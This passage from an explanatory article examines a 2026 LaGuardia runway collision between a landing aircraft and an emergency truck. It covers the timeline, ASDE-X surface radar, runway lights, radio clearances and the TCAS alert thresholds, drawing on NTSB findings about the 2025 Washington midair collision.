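| 23:37:04 | 4,400 feet away | The controller clears the trucks to cross |
| 23:37:07 | 3,700 feet away | The truck starts to move |
| 23:37:12 | 2,550 feet away | The controller gives another aircraft a taxi instruction, then tells the truck to stop |
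| 23:37:17 | Touches down 1,450 feet away | The truck has passed the line where vehicles must wait, at 24 mph |
| 23:37:20 | Brakes | The controller repeats the order; the truck is 100 feet from the runway at 29 mph |
| 23:37:21 | Still braking | The red lights go out |
| 23:37:24 (approximate) | Collision at 104 mph or less | The truck has begun to turn left |

### Clearances, radio and lights

If ASDE-X had tracked all seven vehicles perfectly, it would have shown them standing still 460 feet from the runway until 23:37:07, as vehicles waiting to cross normally do. The controller ordered the truck to stop about five seconds after it began to move. A prediction based on the truck's movement could have come only a few seconds before that order, though at that speed a few seconds could have mattered.

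The truck was then about 400 feet from the runway and had room to stop, but it kept accelerating. The firefighter had not known who the first call was for. He understood only when he heard the truck's call sign, and then noticed they had entered the runway. An earlier alert in the tower would have helped only if the controller's order had then reached the crew in a form they understood.

The vehicles had first called the tower at 23:35:47, when the aircraft was 3.7 nautical miles from the crossing, but another transmission blocked the call. Almost a minute later, the controller asked which vehicle needed to cross. He was also handling the ground controller's frequency because his colleague was coordinating the response to an emergency at a terminal.

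ASDE-X turns on the red lights at the crossings when an aircraft approaches the runway, using only the aircraft's track, and does not need to track the trucks. The lights came on 13 seconds before the controller cleared the trucks to cross, so the crew had a red signal that contradicted the spoken permission. The lights are designed to go out two to three seconds before the aircraft reaches each crossing, and they went out when the truck was at the edge of the runway. The truck also had a tablet that could alert the crew when they approached a runway, but it could not detect an impending collision.

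The NTSB has not yet determined the cause of the accident. Two controllers were on duty at the time, the normal number for that shift. In August 2026, ABC News' *FAA looking to fire LaGuardia air traffic controllers after deadly March collision* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the FAA wanted to dismiss two others who had allegedly left about an hour early that night. The controllers' union said it was discussing the allegations with the FAA.

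### Silence or alarm

TCAS and ASDE-X both give no alert when a track is too uncertain, and TCAS also gives none near the ground, however good the track is. TCAS gives no resolution advisories below 900 feet in a descent or 1,100 feet in a climb (Wagner, 2026, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB's board). Its designers chose these limits to reduce needless alerts.

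On 29 January 2025 an airliner below that limit collided with an army helicopter near Washington, killing 67 people. The airliner's crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision but no instruction to manoeuvre. In a simulation of the accident, ACAS Xa gave the traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier, but it would not have given an instruction either, because it has the same altitude limits. When the investigators lowered the limit to 300 feet in their simulations, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90%.

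Wagner doesn't say how many needless alerts the lower limit would add, and the NTSB has asked the FAA to study whether the change is feasible. Better readings could also have helped. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), a collision-avoidance system using ADS-B In could have first alerted the crew 59 seconds before the collision.

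Maggard explains that the FAA's equipment standards class a missing resolution advisory as "hazardous" and a false one as "major", which is one grade less severe. The FAA also wants pilots to find out promptly when TCAS stops working. In 2006, two aircraft collided over Brazil after the pilots of one failed to notice that their transponder and TCAS were not operating.

A warning about lost tracks would also suit a surface radar. When an ASDE-X display shows no alert, it can mean either that no conflict is likely or that the system cannot determine whether one is. Bollig's monitors give a separate verdict when the risk cannot be determined, and a controller who received that verdict might look out of the window before clearing anyone to cross a runway.

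Sounding the full alarm whenever vehicles near a runway lack reliable tracks would cause too many false alarms. The truck reached the runway 15 seconds after it started to move, and any vehicle waiting in the same place could do the same in front of a landing aircraft. An alarm based on this worst case would therefore sound at every landing while vehicles wait there, and controllers would soon learn to ignore it. Another aircraft landed on runway 4 and safely passed taxiway D less than two minutes before the accident, as the emergency vehicles were gathering.

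Transponders on the trucks would probably have given ASDE-X seven separate tracks. But the system still would not have received the clearance to cross, because the controller gave it by voice and ASDE-X takes its data from radar, transponders, position broadcasts and other automated systems. Until 23:37:07, that clearance was the clearest sign that this truck, unlike others waiting at a runway, was about to cross.
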